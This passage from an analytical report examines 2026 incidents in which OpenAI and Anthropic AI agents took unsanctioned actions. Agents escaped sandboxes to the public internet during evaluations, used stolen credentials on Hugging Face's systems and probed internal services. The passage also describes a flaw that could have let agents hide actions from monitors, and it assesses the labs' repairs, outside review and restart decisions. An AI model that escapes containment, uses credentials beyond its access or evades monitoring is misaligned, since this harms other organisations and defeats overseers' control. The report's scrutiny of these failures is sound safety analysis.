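Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which its models took unsanctioned actions on other organisations' systems. It reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to InfoCom, Anthropic also began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's 23 October announcement.

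External evaluations are harder to restart safely because the developer doesn't control the test environment. OpenAI had such cases too. It disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cyber evaluations run by outsiders, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, in configurations with reduced safeguards. OpenAI could block ExploitGym across its own systems in a day, but to stop an outside test it has to cut off the evaluator's access to the model or persuade the evaluator to stop. Before resuming such work, either company would need evidence about a network it doesn't control.

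### What outsiders have checked

In an update of 29 July, OpenAI (2026) named the outside organisations it was working with. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, assessed the models' behaviour. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate its account of what the models had done on its own network and on Hugging Face's. CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers, so it was checking a client's findings. Hugging Face's evidence is more independent because it had published its own disclosure before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Hugging Face had also found the same stolen credentials and the same outside storage account that the agents used.

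The repairs have had less independent scrutiny. In October, METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The lack of verification matters particularly for the October restart, because OpenAI's claim about the remaining routes to the internet depends on agents being unable to hide from its monitors.

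Two groups inside the company reviewed the investigation and the repairs: OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own safety leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI describes the committee's oversight as independent, and a board is further from the research teams than a manager is. But reviewing the repairs is different from approving a particular restart, and OpenAI has not reported that anyone outside the company had the power to refuse one.

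The entries below compare the four recoveries at OpenAI, using the same questions the retailer's manager would ask. They are based mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

| Recovery | Credentials removed | Cause understood | Permissions reduced | Independent approval | Staged return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model, July | None reported | Partly: OpenAI blamed its persistence | Yes, a monitor could interrupt it | None reported | Partly: it returned under monitoring |
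| Artifactory, 5–7 July | Yes, the ones responders knew of | No, only the administrator route | Slightly | None reported | No |
| After 20 July | Yes, and OpenAI began rebuilding the affected systems | Partly: several contributing causes | Yes, for each workload | None reported; outsiders examined behaviour | Yes |
| After 20 September | Stolen credentials had no reported part in the escape | The route, yes; the behaviour, unclear | Yes, with tighter isolation | None reported; some fixes unverified | Unclear: training and internal use resumed the same day |

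### Why the order of events doesn't settle the cause

The intrusion into Hugging Face came soon after the restart of 7 July, which followed an incomplete repair of Artifactory. A longer stop would have prevented this intrusion, because the agents could act only while the evaluations were running. Repairing Artifactory more thoroughly might not have been enough. Agents had already used exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, in two cases through a separate service that gave some workloads access to the web. They might have found another route even if OpenAI had closed every one through Artifactory.

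The sequence also doesn't show how much the model's training contributed. Internal Model 1 had learned in an environment with a message board, and it then built one. But it also had tasks it apparently couldn't solve, a very large reasoning budget, no production safeguards, no monitoring of its reasoning, and a shared service with undiscovered flaws. OpenAI found that probing rose during training and that training sometimes rewarded it. Both findings fit the view that the model had learned to probe, but neither shows what the agents would have done without that training. To find out, researchers could run ExploitGym in a sealed copy of the old environment, once with Internal Model 1 and once with a version saved before the message board appeared. They could then repeat the test without the 198 unsolved tasks. OpenAI's test with ChatGPT's instructions and control software is closer to such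 an experiment because it changed the setting and measured the effect, though OpenAI called the results of a similar test preliminary.

The same caution applies to success. OpenAI described the September escape as the first incident of its kind since July, and 62 days separate 20 July from 20 September. If escapes happened at random at that average rate, and the October repairs had changed nothing, the chance of getting through the 22 days from 1 to 23 October without one would be

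e^(−22/62) ≈ 0.70

Two escapes are too few to estimate a rate well. OpenAI had also paused much of its training for part of the summer, so the rate per day of training was probably higher. Even so, three weeks without an escape after the restart would be little evidence that the new isolation works.
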